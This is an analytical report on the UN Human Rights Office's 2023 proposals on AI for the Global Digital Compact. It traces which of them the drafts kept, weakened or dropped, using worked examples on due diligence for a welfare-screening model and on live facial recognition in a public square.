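# The UN Human Rights Office's proposals on AI for the Global Digital Compact, and what the adopted text kept

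## The Office's submission and how the Compact was negotiated

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). UN member states adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In April 2023, while the UN was still collecting ideas for the Compact, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) submitted its proposals in writing. It asked states to use human rights law as the framework for the whole Compact, to make technology companies check their products for harm to people's rights, and to ban or suspend the uses of AI that most threaten those rights.

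In the adopted text, states commit to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies. They also call on companies to carry out the checks that OHCHR wanted, but don't explicitly promise to require them by law. The Compact contains no ban or moratorium (a suspension until safeguards exist) on any use of AI.

### What OHCHR can do

*Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a profile on the digital policy site Digital Watch, describes OHCHR as part of the UN Secretariat, the international staff who work for the UN rather than for any one government. The opening footnote of OHCHR's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) cites General Assembly resolution 48/141 as the source of its mandate to promote and protect all human rights for all people. Volker Türk was High Commissioner during the negotiations.

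The Office investigates, reports and advises, but it has no vote in the General Assembly and cannot impose obligations on states. It therefore had no more formal power over the Compact's wording than a campaign group did.

OHCHR could appeal to law that states had already accepted. International human rights law consists of the treaties and other rules that legally bind states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. States may restrict many of these rights, but only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty, but a government that uses software to discriminate against a minority may be breaking a treaty it has ratified, whatever the Compact contains.

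Human rights treaties place duties on states, so for companies the UN usually relies on the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected member states, endorsed the principles unanimously in 2011. They say that states must protect people from harm by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect rights, and victims should have access to a remedy.

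The main practice that the Guiding Principles expect of companies is human rights due diligence, which means continually working to find, prevent and reduce the harm a business may do to people's rights, and accounting for how it deals with that harm. The term here concerns risks to other people, rather than to the buyer or investor as in ordinary commercial use. A firm that sells face-recognition software to police forces would have to ask, before the sale and again during use, whom the software misidentifies, what officers do with a match, and how a wrongly arrested person can complain, and then act on the answers. *Joint Recommendations & Resources for the United Nations Global Digital Compact* (2024), by the campaign groups Access Now and ECNL, asks for due diligence from public authorities too, "including all UN bodies".

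### How OHCHR built the submission

The submission has a short introduction and eight thematic chapters: connectivity, internet governance, technical standards, cybersecurity, online content, privacy, automated systems, and regulation with an emphasis on the private sector. Each chapter is divided into "core principles", which OHCHR regarded as settled, and "key commitments", which set out what states and companies should now do.

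OHCHR's main messages, set out in the introduction, were that people have the same rights online and offline and that states are already legally bound by the relevant standards. It argued that human rights should be an overarching framework for the Compact rather than one theme among several, and that companies, civil society and other outsiders should have a real part in the process. It also gave a tactical reason for building on existing commitments: reopening them "could lead to retrogression", that is, to a text that requires less than the law already does.

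That reasoning explains why so much of the submission restates older documents. Many entries end with a UN document number, and the AI chapter, titled "Automated systems ('Artificial intelligence')", relies almost entirely on A/HRC/48/31, OHCHR's 2021 report on privacy in the digital age. Six of the chapter's seven core principles cite that report, as do all four of the long quotations that open its key commitments. The seventeen shorter recommendations to states and businesses that follow also come from the report. The lettering in the list for states jumps from (g) to (i), which suggests that somebody copied a longer list and dropped an item.

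Because the chapter depended on a single report from 2021, it was already somewhat dated when OHCHR sent it. The report came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and the chapter covers uses of AI such as facial recognition, biometric surveillance, policing, welfare and hiring. It does not mention generative AI. OHCHR's general rule, that legal requirements should be stricter where the risk to rights is higher, can also cover chatbots, but the submission did not show negotiators how to apply it to the systems that were then dominating public debate.

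The AI chapter also has less political backing than some others. When OHCHR asked states to refrain from internet shutdowns, it could cite a Human Rights Council resolution (A/HRC/RES/47/16), which states themselves had adopted. The AI chapter cites no such resolution, only reports by OHCHR and the Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation. A report to the Council sets out its author's position and does not commit governments to anything. The legal principles in the chapter bind states in any case, but its specific policy conclusions, above all the bans and moratoriums, were the Office's own reading of what those principles require.

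Türk repeated the general message in public, calling in July 2023 for AI governance grounded in human rights, which he described as an "essential foundation" that could supply guardrails. The digital-rights alliance AUDRi quoted him in its *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) and added its own link to the negotiations, calling the Compact an immediate opportunity for governments to start. In a July 2025 statement carried by ReliefWeb, after the Compact's adoption, Türk recalled that states had committed in it to a digital space that respects human rights.

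### From the 2021 proposal to rev. 3

UN Secretary-General António Guterres first proposed a Global Digital Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report on the future of international cooperation. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* records that the UN then invited governments, companies, campaign groups and its own agencies to submit written contributions by 30 April 2023. OHCHR's submission was one of these.

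Governments had begun talks by then. The timeline in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* starts in October 2022, when the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators to chair the negotiations and draft the text. They held consultations from January to June 2023, including eight sessions on single themes. The session on human rights online was on 8 May and the one on AI was on 25 May. This was close to what OHCHR had warned against, which was treating rights as one topic among several.

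Guterres set out his own proposals in May 2023, in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda Policy brief 5* (2023), dated 25 April. He called for a Compact "anchored in universal human rights" and complained that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. He also proposed an advisory mechanism on digital human rights, facilitated by OHCHR. OHCHR had not requested this in its submission.

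The co-facilitators closed the 2023 round with an issues paper. Their covering letter of 1 September, United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2023), said that year's advances in AI had made a common framework more urgent. In October Zambia replaced Rwanda as co-facilitator alongside Sweden, and the two countries' ambassadors led the talks to the end. After further consultations in February and March 2024, they produced the first full text, known as the zero draft. The General Assembly's president released it on 1 April with United Nations' *Letter from President General Assembly on Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* (2024).

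Three revisions followed in just over three months. States held a first reading of the zero draft on 2 and 3 May, and the co-facilitators issued rev. 1 on 15 May. That revision drew on spoken and written comments from member states and observers, according to IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Rev. 2 came out on 26 June and rev. 3 on 11 July.

Some of the changes narrowed the scope of the whole Compact. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact rev2* still included international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, among the agreement's legal foundations. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) omitted that reference from the paragraph on foundations and added a phrase limiting the Compact's goal and commitments to "the non-military domain". The adopted text kept this phrase, so the Compact's provisions on AI and human rights do not cover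 military AI.

### From rev. 3 to adoption

The co-facilitators hoped rev. 3 would be the last version and put it under a silence procedure, in which the chairs circulate a text and treat it as agreed if no state objects by a deadline. IISD's *Silence broken on Summit of the Future outcomes talks continue* (2024) reported that several delegations objected and the talks went on. No new text appeared for some weeks. The Internet Governance Forum (2024), a UN-convened forum on internet policy, still treated rev. 3 as the current draft when it wrote to the co-facilitators on 19 August.

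On 28 August Alexander (2024) sent rev. 4, dated 27 August, to a mailing list on internet governance. Another participant, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, replied that this text was also under silence, until 3 p.m. on 29 August. After a quick reading, Alexander thought the draft kept the new AI panel, the annual dialogue on AI and the proposal for a new UN office, but had become more cautious about digital public infrastructure. A later message in the thread quotes a text dated 6 September. At least two versions therefore followed rev. 3, and anyone who ends a comparison there can mistake a July compromise for the final one.

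The last stage took place under the new president of the General Assembly, Philemon Yang of Cameroon. After several days of meetings with member states, Yang (2024) sent all delegations the Pact with its annexes on 20 September and urged them to join a consensus.

Russia's representative introduced an amendment about non-interference in states' internal affairs on behalf of Belarus, Nicaragua and Russia (UN General Assembly, *3rd plenary meeting*, 2024). He warned that if the amendment failed, Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on the Compact, especially on three subjects, one of which was OHCHR. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China's. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes as resolution 79/1 without a vote (United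 Nations, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, press release).

The vote concerned only whether to consider the amendment, so the 143 votes are not evidence of support for OHCHR's role. Russia's representative complained that delegations had never sat down together to negotiate the Pact paragraph by paragraph. However, IISD had reported that a section-by-section reading of the Compact, at least, was scheduled for 6 and 7 June.

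### Comparing the texts, and the problem of influence

OHCHR's proposals are classed here as kept, weakened or absent in the adopted Compact. A proposal is kept if the Compact contains the same commitment, addressed to the same party and with similar force. It is weakened if the Compact deals with the subject but narrows the duty, makes it vaguer, or replaces a commitment by states with an appeal to others. It is absent if nothing in the Compact corresponds to it. The Compact's choice of verb matters because "we commit to" binds the signatories politically in a way that "we call on" and "we acknowledge" do not.

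Two proposals from outside the AI chapter show the difference between keeping a proposal and weakening it. OHCHR asked states to refrain from internet shutdowns, and they committed to do so in both rev. 3 and the final text, so that proposal was kept. OHCHR also asked them to promote and protect strong encryption. That proposal was weakened, because in both texts states promised only that their laws on surveillance and encryption would comply with international law, which was already required.

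Similar wording in OHCHR's submission and the Compact does not prove that OHCHR influenced the text, because many others wanted the same things. Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024), a machine-generated account that should be read with some caution, describes participants in the February 2024 talks pressing for a Compact based on human rights. In April, Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) applauded the co-facilitators for making human rights a cross-cutting principle. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) lists a reference to due diligence among the additions in rev. 1. OHCHR had asked for due diligence a year earlier, but Access Now and ECNL also asked for it, and the co-facilitators wrote rev. 1 after hearing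 from governments.

Shared sources make the submission's influence even harder to trace. In his brief, Guterres suggested that states consider prohibiting technologies whose impacts human rights law cannot justify, in wording very close to a passage that OHCHR quoted in its submission. Both documents date from April 2023 and the passage comes from the 2021 report, so both most likely drew on that report. The commitment on shutdowns could likewise have come directly from the Council resolution. Better evidence of influence would be a delegation's written proposal that cites the submission, or a distinctive phrase with no earlier source. The submission contains few such phrases because OHCHR chose to restate existing texts.

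Losses are easier to trace than gains because successive drafts show where wording was cut or softened. *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact*, an assessment by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, found that the text grew vaguer and OHCHR's role was scaled back as negotiators sought consensus. ECNL (2024) and allied campaigners had raised this concern during the talks, warning in July 2024 that without a proper function for the Office, its work on technology and business would "gather dust on the shelf". The drafts do not show which governments asked for each cut, but Russia objected to the provisions on OHCHR in its statement on the day of adoption.

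## Human rights law as the framework, and the duties of companies

OHCHR's broadest request was that negotiators treat human rights law as the framework for the entire Compact. It argued that human rights are universal, that states have already accepted them as binding law, and that they offer guidance on every theme the UN had listed for the Compact, from connectivity to AI. It also argued that a text built on them would be easier to agree on because it would not reopen settled questions.

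### How well the argument holds

Few governments openly dispute that everyone has human rights, but their legal duties differ because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. When OHCHR wrote its proposals, China had signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and free expression. The United States had signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers work and social security. Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in those two countries.

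The submission cites the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights alongside the treaties. Every UN member has accepted the Charter, which commits them to promote human rights without discrimination. This gives all states a common minimum, but with little detail. For example, the Charter does not mention privacy, which is covered in the Universal Declaration, a document that is not a treaty.

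The claim that human rights law gives guidance on every theme is true in general but weaker for specific policies. The tests of necessity and proportionality would probably rule out scanning every face in a city's main square to catch shoplifters. But the duty to respect privacy does not by itself oblige companies to diversify the workforce that develops AI, or states to fund research on explaining AI decisions, both of which the submission recommends. These measures may be sensible, but a government could meet its legal duty in other ways.

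OHCHR could answer that some of its practical recommendations are necessary for obeying the law. If nobody can examine how a system reaches its decisions, a court cannot tell whether the system discriminates. The submission therefore urges states to avoid AI systems that can seriously harm rights but that nobody can meaningfully audit. The appeal to existing law supports some of the submission's requests, such as auditing, much better than others, such as workforce diversity.

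The negotiations tested the claim that building on existing law avoids reopening it. The United Nations zero draft said that laws on surveillance and encryption should be consistent with international standards on privacy, free expression and due process. Rev. 1 reduced this to compliance with international law. On internet shutdowns, rev. 3 still required any restriction on access to respect legality, necessity and proportionality. The final text has no such reference. Civil society groups criticised the omission in ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*, a joint statement on the adoption, because they feared that people might misread the Compact as lowering existing standards. OHCHR was right to worry about retrogression, but restating a norm in a negotiated text also gives governments a chance to shorten it. The result might have been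 weaker still without the appeal to existing law.

### The framework in the drafts and the final text

The Compact adopts the framework as a general principle. Principle 8(c) describes the Compact as "anchored in international law, including international human rights law", wording that was already in the United Nations text of rev. 3. The principle covers economic and social rights as well as civil and political ones, online and offline. In paragraph 52, states commit to pursue the benefits of AI and reduce its risks in full respect of human rights law.

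The more detailed commitments are in Objective 3. In the zero draft, its title set the goal of an inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space, and rev. 1 added that this space should respect, protect and promote human rights. The provisions in the table below became stronger in some places and weaker in others before reaching their final wording in rev. 2.

| Adopted paragraph | Zero draft | Rev. 1 | Rev. 2 and final text |
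|---|---|---|---|
| 22, states | Will "apply" human rights law | Will "apply" it | Will "uphold" it |
| 22, companies | Have roles under the UN Guiding Principles | Should "uphold" the Principles | Should "apply" the Principles |
| 23(a), national legislation | Must comply with international law | Adds human rights law | Covers implementation too, but refers to "obligations" |
| 23(b), safeguards | General safeguards against harm to rights | Adds due diligence | Adds oversight and remedy |
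| 25(a), companies | Should incorporate human rights law and principles | Should respect and apply both | Should respect rights and principles; omits "law" |

The gain in paragraph 23(a) matters because "international law" alone covers everything from trade to shipping. Once rev. 1 named human rights law, a government could no longer say that the promise was about other areas of law. Rev. 2 extended the promise from the content of laws to the way officials carry them out. It also added the word "obligations", which limits the promise to rules that already bind the state and so excludes recommendations such as OHCHR's.

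The change from "apply" to "uphold" in paragraph 22 is a small loss. A regulator applies human rights law when it uses the law to decide whether the police may buy a particular tool, but a government can say that it upholds the law without pointing to any such decision. Still, rev. 2 only swapped the verbs used for states and companies, and the law binds states whichever verb the text uses. The zero draft also promised to "fulfill" human rights, which in human rights law means taking positive steps, such as funding an appeals service for people who lose benefits. Rev. 1 dropped that word, and no later version restored it.

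OHCHR had also wanted human rights in the chapters on other subjects, with less success. In rev. 3, Objectives 1 and 2 do not mention human rights, although they deal with connectivity, digital skills, the digital economy and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). A digital identity scheme can shut people without papers out of public services. Global Partners Digital's *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) had asked for explicit human rights conditions on such infrastructure, and on transfers of technology between countries. The Compact kept OHCHR's proposal as a principle, 8(c), which covers these systems in general terms, but weakened it in application because no commitment in the two objectives explains what the principle requires of them.

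Paragraph 64 adds the further qualification that states will implement the Compact in a way that takes account of national realities and policies. A government that dislikes a commitment can cite this paragraph as a reason for doing less. Rev. 1 already had a similar clause, so the qualification was not a last-minute concession.

A state cannot use the paragraph to escape a treaty, because under the law of treaties it may not cite its domestic law to justify breaking one. The paragraph poses a greater risk to commitments that go beyond clear treaty duties, such as the one on due diligence, because fewer legal obligations still bind the state if its government invokes national policy.

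### Due diligence on a welfare-screening model

To see what due diligence involves, suppose a company sells a national welfare agency a model that scores benefit claims for fraud risk.

The submission expects technology companies to adopt a human rights policy and to have senior managers oversee the risks, including any that arise from the business model. Here the managers should look at the contract first. If the agency pays a fee for every claim the model flags as suspicious, the company earns more by flagging more people, whether or not they have cheated.

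The company then has to identify who could suffer harm, and how. It asks the agency what happens after a claimant is flagged. If payments stop at once, a mistake could leave a family unable to pay its rent. It also talks to claimants' groups, who might point out that a model trained on people with steady wages may wrongly flag seasonal workers because their incomes are irregular.

Next it tests the model on past claims that investigators found to be honest. Say there are 100,000 of them, 90,000 from people born in the country and 10,000 from immigrants. The model wrongly flags 2% of the first group and 6% of the second, or 1,800 and 600 people. Immigrants therefore file a tenth of the honest claims but make up a quarter of the people wrongly flagged. The overall error rate of 2.4% might look acceptable, but it doesn't show this disparity.

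The company then has to act on this finding. It could correct the data behind the disparity and test again. It could also insist on a contract that requires a caseworker to review each flagged claim while payments continue. If the disparity remains, or the agency wants automatic suspensions, the company may have to turn down the sale.

The work continues after the sale because claimants and benefit rules change, and busy caseworkers may start to approve every flag without reading the file. The company and the agency should keep comparing error rates between groups. They can account for what they find by publishing the assessments, telling claimants that a model scored them, and letting outside auditors examine the model.

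Some people will still lose money wrongly. They need somewhere to complain and a person who can reverse the decision, and the agency should repay them. If the company caused or contributed to the harm, the submission expects it to provide a remedy or cooperate in one. Here, that could include finding everyone else affected by the same fault.

The agency also has to do due diligence, because the submission's request covers states as well as companies. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025), a panel of independent experts, studied states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. It observed that many do this without adequate safeguards, according to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a summary of the group's presentation to the Human Rights Council.

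In June 2026 OHCHR published a report on due diligence for AI. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises the report's warning that AI often enters public administration through contracts with private companies, under procurement rules that may lack binding human rights standards. OHCHR also asks for checks that can detect harm to whole groups. In the example, no claimant could have discovered the threefold difference in error rates from the letter stopping their benefits.

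### A legal duty or an appeal

If due diligence is voluntary, the company can skip it and underbid a more careful competitor for the agency's contract. A claimant might be able to challenge the agency's decision, but would have no rule to cite against the company for failing to test its model. OHCHR therefore asked states to adopt measures "mandating effective human rights due diligence by technology companies". It also asked them to ensure that victims have effective remedies, and to review the barriers people face in taking technology companies to court.

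In its submission, OHCHR recommends a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory measures and accepts that self-regulation can sometimes avoid heavy-handed intervention. Companies can also treat a legal duty as a paperwork exercise; the company in the example could file an assessment that reports the 2.4% figure and nothing else. OHCHR's 2026 report deals with this problem better than the submission. According to CADE's summary, the report recommends giving supervisory authorities powers to investigate companies and require independent audits in higher-risk contexts. This requires a regulator with enough staff, which not every state has.

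The zero draft called on companies to carry out due diligence but did not include it in states' own commitments. Rev. 1 added it to those commitments in paragraph 23(b), and rev. 2 added effective oversight and remedy mechanisms. In the adopted text, paragraph 23(b) comes closest to what OHCHR requested, but it does not specify whose due diligence is meant. One government could read it as a promise to pass a law for companies, and another as a promise to check only the systems that its own ministries use.

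In paragraphs 22 and 25 of the Compact, states only "call on" companies to act. This report classifies the proposal for mandatory due diligence as weakened. It classifies the general request on remedy as kept, because states themselves commit in paragraph 23(b) to establish remedy mechanisms. The Compact left out OHCHR's point about barriers to the courts.

Removing "law" from paragraph 25(a) matters less, because it fits the usual legal position that human rights treaties bind states and not companies. The omission from rev. 1 of the zero draft's call for impact assessments specific to children's rights is more serious. OHCHR had quoted a UN committee's view that states should require such assessments from business.

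Even so, "call on" is somewhat firmer than the language states had used shortly before. A 2023 Human Rights Council text only encourages states and companies to implement the Guiding Principles, and describes states as the "primary duty-bearers".

### Civil society's verdict and Türk's later demands

Twenty-two organisations and two individual experts signed the joint statement that ARTICLE 19 published after the Compact was adopted. They welcomed the application of human rights law to digital technologies and the explicit references to due diligence. But they found states' obligations too weak and too unevenly spread through the text, and thought the language on accountability, especially for the largest technology companies, could have been stronger. The wording of the drafts supports both complaints.

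Peter Micek of Access Now gave a similar assessment in *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, an interview with CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. He called the emphasis on human rights "a major victory" but saw no groundbreaking new principles in the Compact. Access Now had signed the joint statement, so his assessment is not independent of it. However, he credited the Compact with recognising the need for strong encryption, while the statement called the same language vague. He also said that groups could not tell how the UN had used their submissions.

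Türk has since asked for more than states agreed to in 2024. On 1 April 2026 (GANHRI, 2026), he addressed the annual conference in Geneva of GANHRI, the global alliance of national human rights institutions, which are official bodies that monitor human rights in their own countries. He urged them to document the effects of AI and use the evidence to seek accountability under existing laws. Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference* quotes him as saying that new legal frameworks should follow the Compact's vision, and that this "also means advocating for mandatory human rights due diligence" for AI. Paragraph 23(b) could be read to include such a requirement, but states did not explicitly promise it.

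In November 2025, he reaffirmed his support for negotiations on a legally binding agreement on business and human rights, UN News (2025) reported. In an open letter of September 2026, he called voluntary self-regulation by the companies building the most advanced AI "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

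National law has moved some way in this direction. According to ReliefWeb, the UN Working Group found in 2025 that states were increasingly replacing voluntary guidelines with binding legislation on AI and human rights, though the rules were fragmented and had broad exceptions.

Governments acting together have been more cautious. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. The resolution's preamble cites the Compact and calls for due diligence to help states and businesses find and address harm. Like paragraph 64 of the Compact, the resolution allows for differences in national contexts and capacities.

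## Bans, moratoriums and safeguards for AI systems

Due diligence leaves decisions about risky AI systems to the companies or agencies that want to use them. For the systems most dangerous to people's rights, OHCHR wanted governments to decide by law before anyone deployed them.

### The graded scheme

OHCHR proposed that legal requirements become stricter as the risk to human rights rises, starting with sectors such as policing, welfare, employment and health care. Its strictest proposals were that states ban AI applications that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law, and impose moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist.

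Banning a use of AI assumes that no safeguard could make it lawful. A moratorium fits cases where nobody yet knows whether safeguards could, and it shifts the burden of proof. A police force that wants to use an AI tool has to show that the tool is safe, whereas normally a person harmed by it would have to prove the harm in court.

The submission gives no example of a system to ban. *The right to privacy in the digital age*, the 2021 OHCHR report that the AI chapter draws on, gave two: government social scoring of individuals, and systems that sort people into groups on grounds that discrimination law prohibits. The submission quotes the surrounding passage but replaces the examples with an ellipsis.

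Without them the proposal is close to circular, since a state already breaks the law if it uses a system that cannot comply with the law. A statutory ban could still stop a purchase before the system harms anyone, and it could bind private companies. The 2021 report describes a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that pooled data on people's work, housing, education and benefits, and that authorities aimed at poor and minority neighbourhoods. A court banned it for infringing privacy, but only after the authorities had started using it.

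OHCHR was also inconsistent about when a moratorium should end. One passage in the submission would keep it until states are sure that use of the technology "cannot violate human rights". No police tool could meet that condition, because an officer can misuse any of them. Another passage requires only adequate safeguards. For remote biometric recognition, which identifies people at a distance from features such as the face or gait, authorities would have to demonstrate compliance with privacy standards and show that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. This last condition is the most workable, because a regulator can test it.

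### Live facial recognition in a public square

Suppose the police want cameras in a city's main square to compare every passing face with a watchlist of 200 people wanted for violent crimes. This would interfere with the privacy of everyone who crosses the square. The usual conditions for restricting a right therefore apply, and the restriction must also leave the essence of the right intact.

**Basis in law.** OHCHR explains that the law must specify in detail when officials may interfere with privacy, so a general power to keep order is not enough. Here, the law should state who can go on the watchlist, who approves each deployment and how long the police may keep the images.

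Finding violent offenders is a legitimate aim for police cameras, but recording who attends an opposition rally is not, so the law also has to stop the police from using the same cameras for that.

To pass the **necessity** test, the police must show that the system can achieve the aim and that no less invasive method would work as well. If they have current addresses for most of the 200 people, they can send officers there instead. Software that claims to read emotions from faces would probably fail this test, because the 2021 report found that it lacks a solid scientific basis.

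**Proportionality.** Suppose 50,000 people cross the square in a day, five of them on the watchlist. The software recognises four of the five and wrongly matches one in every thousand of the others. Officers receive 54 alerts, 50 of them for the wrong person. Four arrests for violent crime are a real benefit, but to make them the police have scanned 50,000 faces and may have stopped 50 innocent people. OHCHR also wants states to count the combined effect of their surveillance tools. If the city already tracks phones and number plates, adding the cameras might let the police reconstruct a person's whole day.

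The "essence of the right" condition is the hardest to apply because the 2021 report does not define it. The report cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of privacy. By analogy, permanent face recognition on every street might also compromise it, since nobody could move around the city unidentified.

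The permanent cameras in the square would probably fail this test. A two-hour deployment after a specific threat to life, with a short watchlist and an officer checking each match, might pass. The test therefore doesn't support a total ban on the technology, and OHCHR did not ask for one. It asked for a pause because authorities around the world were already using live recognition. Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, said in 2021 that "we cannot afford to continue playing catch-up regarding AI", according to Biometric Update's *UN rights report calls for moratorium on remote biometrics in public*.

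A moratorium would also leave some of the violent suspects free for longer and make it harder for the police to gather evidence of how the software performs in a real crowd. The submission does not say whether supervised trials could go ahead during a moratorium, although authorities would need such evidence to get it lifted.

### The exception for serious crime

One commitment in the submission's privacy chapter would allow biometric recognition in public spaces only to prevent or investigate serious crime or serious threats to public safety, and only if the use meets every requirement of human rights law. Read alone, this commitment would let police use the technology now if they met those conditions, which the moratorium in the AI chapter would not allow.

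The moratorium and the serious-crime exception can fit together as stages. States would first suspend all remote recognition in public, then allow it only for serious crime once they had the safeguards. The privacy chapter supports this reading because it has its own moratorium on biometric systems that can identify people in public places. But OHCHR never set out the order. It took the serious-crime clause from a different report, A/HRC/51/17, and did not connect it to the passage from 2021. It also left "serious crime" undefined. A government that opposed a moratorium could have quoted OHCHR's text to argue for an exception.

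### Safeguards for systems that stay in use

OHCHR asked for safeguards on AI systems that states neither ban nor suspend. One is transparency, which means telling the public and the people affected that a system is in use, and giving more information where the possible harm is greater. The 2021 report also suggested public registers of the AI tools that matter most for human rights. In the square, the police could put up signs and publish the watchlist criteria and the number of false matches.

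Explainability means that people can find out why a system produced a particular result. In 2021, OHCHR recommended that states require adequate explainability for all AI-supported decisions that can significantly affect human rights (item (h) in its list for states). OHCHR dropped this recommendation from the otherwise matching list in its submission, before governments began negotiating the text. It still called explainability important and asked states and companies to fund research on it.

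Outside audits can make up for some of that loss. An auditor can run thousands of test photographs through a face-recognition system and count the errors for each group without knowing why the software makes them. OHCHR asked states to enable such audits and to prevent companies from using intellectual property rights to block scrutiny. But such an audit would not show why the system matched a particular person.

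OHCHR also wanted independent oversight, which courts, parliaments and regulators could share. It wanted human supervision and decision-making to be mandatory where harm to rights is likely. An officer who compares the two faces before stopping anyone could catch many of the 50 false matches, but only with enough time to look and the authority to overrule the software. Anyone the police wrongly stop should have access to a remedy.

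### What the Compact contains

| OHCHR's proposal | Adopted Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules for higher risks | States recognise the need for a "risk-based approach" (50) | Weakened |
| Ban on AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Nothing | Absent |
| Moratoriums, including on remote biometric recognition | Nothing | Absent |
| Much more transparency about AI in use | States will promote transparency (55(d)) | Weakened |
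| Work on explainability | Nothing | Absent |
| Independent outside audits | States call on companies to commit to auditable public reports (32(b)) | Weakened |
| Independent oversight | States will establish effective oversight (23(b)) | Weakened |
| Mandatory human decision-making where harm is likely | States will promote "robust human oversight" (55(d)) | Weakened |
| Remedy | States will establish remedy mechanisms (23(b)) | Kept |

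Paragraph 50 shares OHCHR's starting point but has no rule for what should happen when a risk is high. It also leaves open which kinds of risk count. OHCHR meant risk to people's rights, but a government could apply the same phrase to risks to national security or economic growth. The phrase entered the text in rev. 1, where it covered all new technologies.

Human oversight is the only safeguard that the talks clearly strengthened. The zero draft had no clause on it. The UN text of rev. 1 added "effective human oversight" to the principles. The wording of the adopted paragraph 55(d) first appeared in rev. 2, as paragraph 53(d). It commits states to promote oversight, but not to require it before a system can affect someone's rights.

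The United Nations zero draft listed "explainable" among the qualities of trustworthy AI in principle 7(g). Rev. 1 dropped the word, and later versions did not restore it.

The Compact does not mention biometric recognition, which makes its provision on surveillance, paragraph 31(d), more important. The *Final GEC statement on the GDC Draft Zero* (2024), from the Global Encryption Coalition, an alliance of more than 400 organisations, companies and experts, welcomed the zero draft's "sturdy human rights framework". Three weeks later, rev. 1 reduced the surveillance provision to compliance with international law. This removed both the references to particular rights and the phrase "standards and norms", which could include UN resolutions and expert guidance, while "international law" covers only binding rules.

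One commentary on the drafts, *UN Global Digital Compact*, objected that the shorter clause did not call on states to refrain from mass surveillance or to limit targeted surveillance to what is legal, necessary and proportionate. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories found that the adopted text lacked depth on surveillance, AI and encryption. The criticism is fair, although paragraph 23(a) partly addresses it. In that paragraph, states promise that national legislation on digital technologies will comply with human rights law. The promise would cover a law authorising the cameras in the square, but if police used the cameras without any specific law, their use would be harder to challenge under it.

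### The General Assembly's earlier call

States had accepted something close to OHCHR's ban before they saw the zero draft. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on regulating AI. UN News reported that more than 120 other states had joined the United States in backing it. Paragraph 5 of the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), calls on states and, where applicable, other users of AI to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights.

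The resolution's wording on systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law is nearly identical to OHCHR's test for a ban. Its wording on systems that pose undue risks partly overlaps with OHCHR's proposed moratorium, but doesn't specify which safeguards would make a system acceptable. The resolution also covers only the use of AI systems, while OHCHR wanted moratoriums on their sale as well. It does not call on states to write a ban into their laws, and it names no specific technology. Even so, ARTICLE 19 and other civil society groups strongly commended the wording.

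The zero draft came out eleven days later without this call, and no later version of the Compact included it. The negotiators almost certainly knew of the resolution, because principle 8(i) in the United Nations text of rev. 3 lists the same eleven stages in the life of a technology, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", in the same order as resolution 78/265. The resolution also describes trustworthy AI as "explainable", the word that rev. 1 removed. The earlier call still stands, since the Compact doesn't cancel the resolution and neither text is binding, but a government that consults only the Compact will not find it.

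In resolution 48/4, adopted in 2021, the UN Human Rights Council recognised that AI can pose serious risks to privacy when used for facial recognition, profiling or scoring people. OHCHR's submission cited the resolution in support of encryption but not in its AI chapter, where it would have shown that states had already acknowledged these risks.

### The limit to non-military uses

Earlier drafts of the Compact applied the phrase "non-military domain" only to particular subjects, such as AI and cybersecurity in rev. 2. Paragraph 4 of rev. 3 extended it to the entire Compact. Resolution 78/265 also covers AI only in the non-military domain.

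The phrase excludes autonomous weapons and software that selects military targets, which states were dealing with separately. Human Rights Watch (2024) described General Assembly resolution 78/241, on autonomous weapons, as a sign that governments were ready to act, and urged them to negotiate a treaty.

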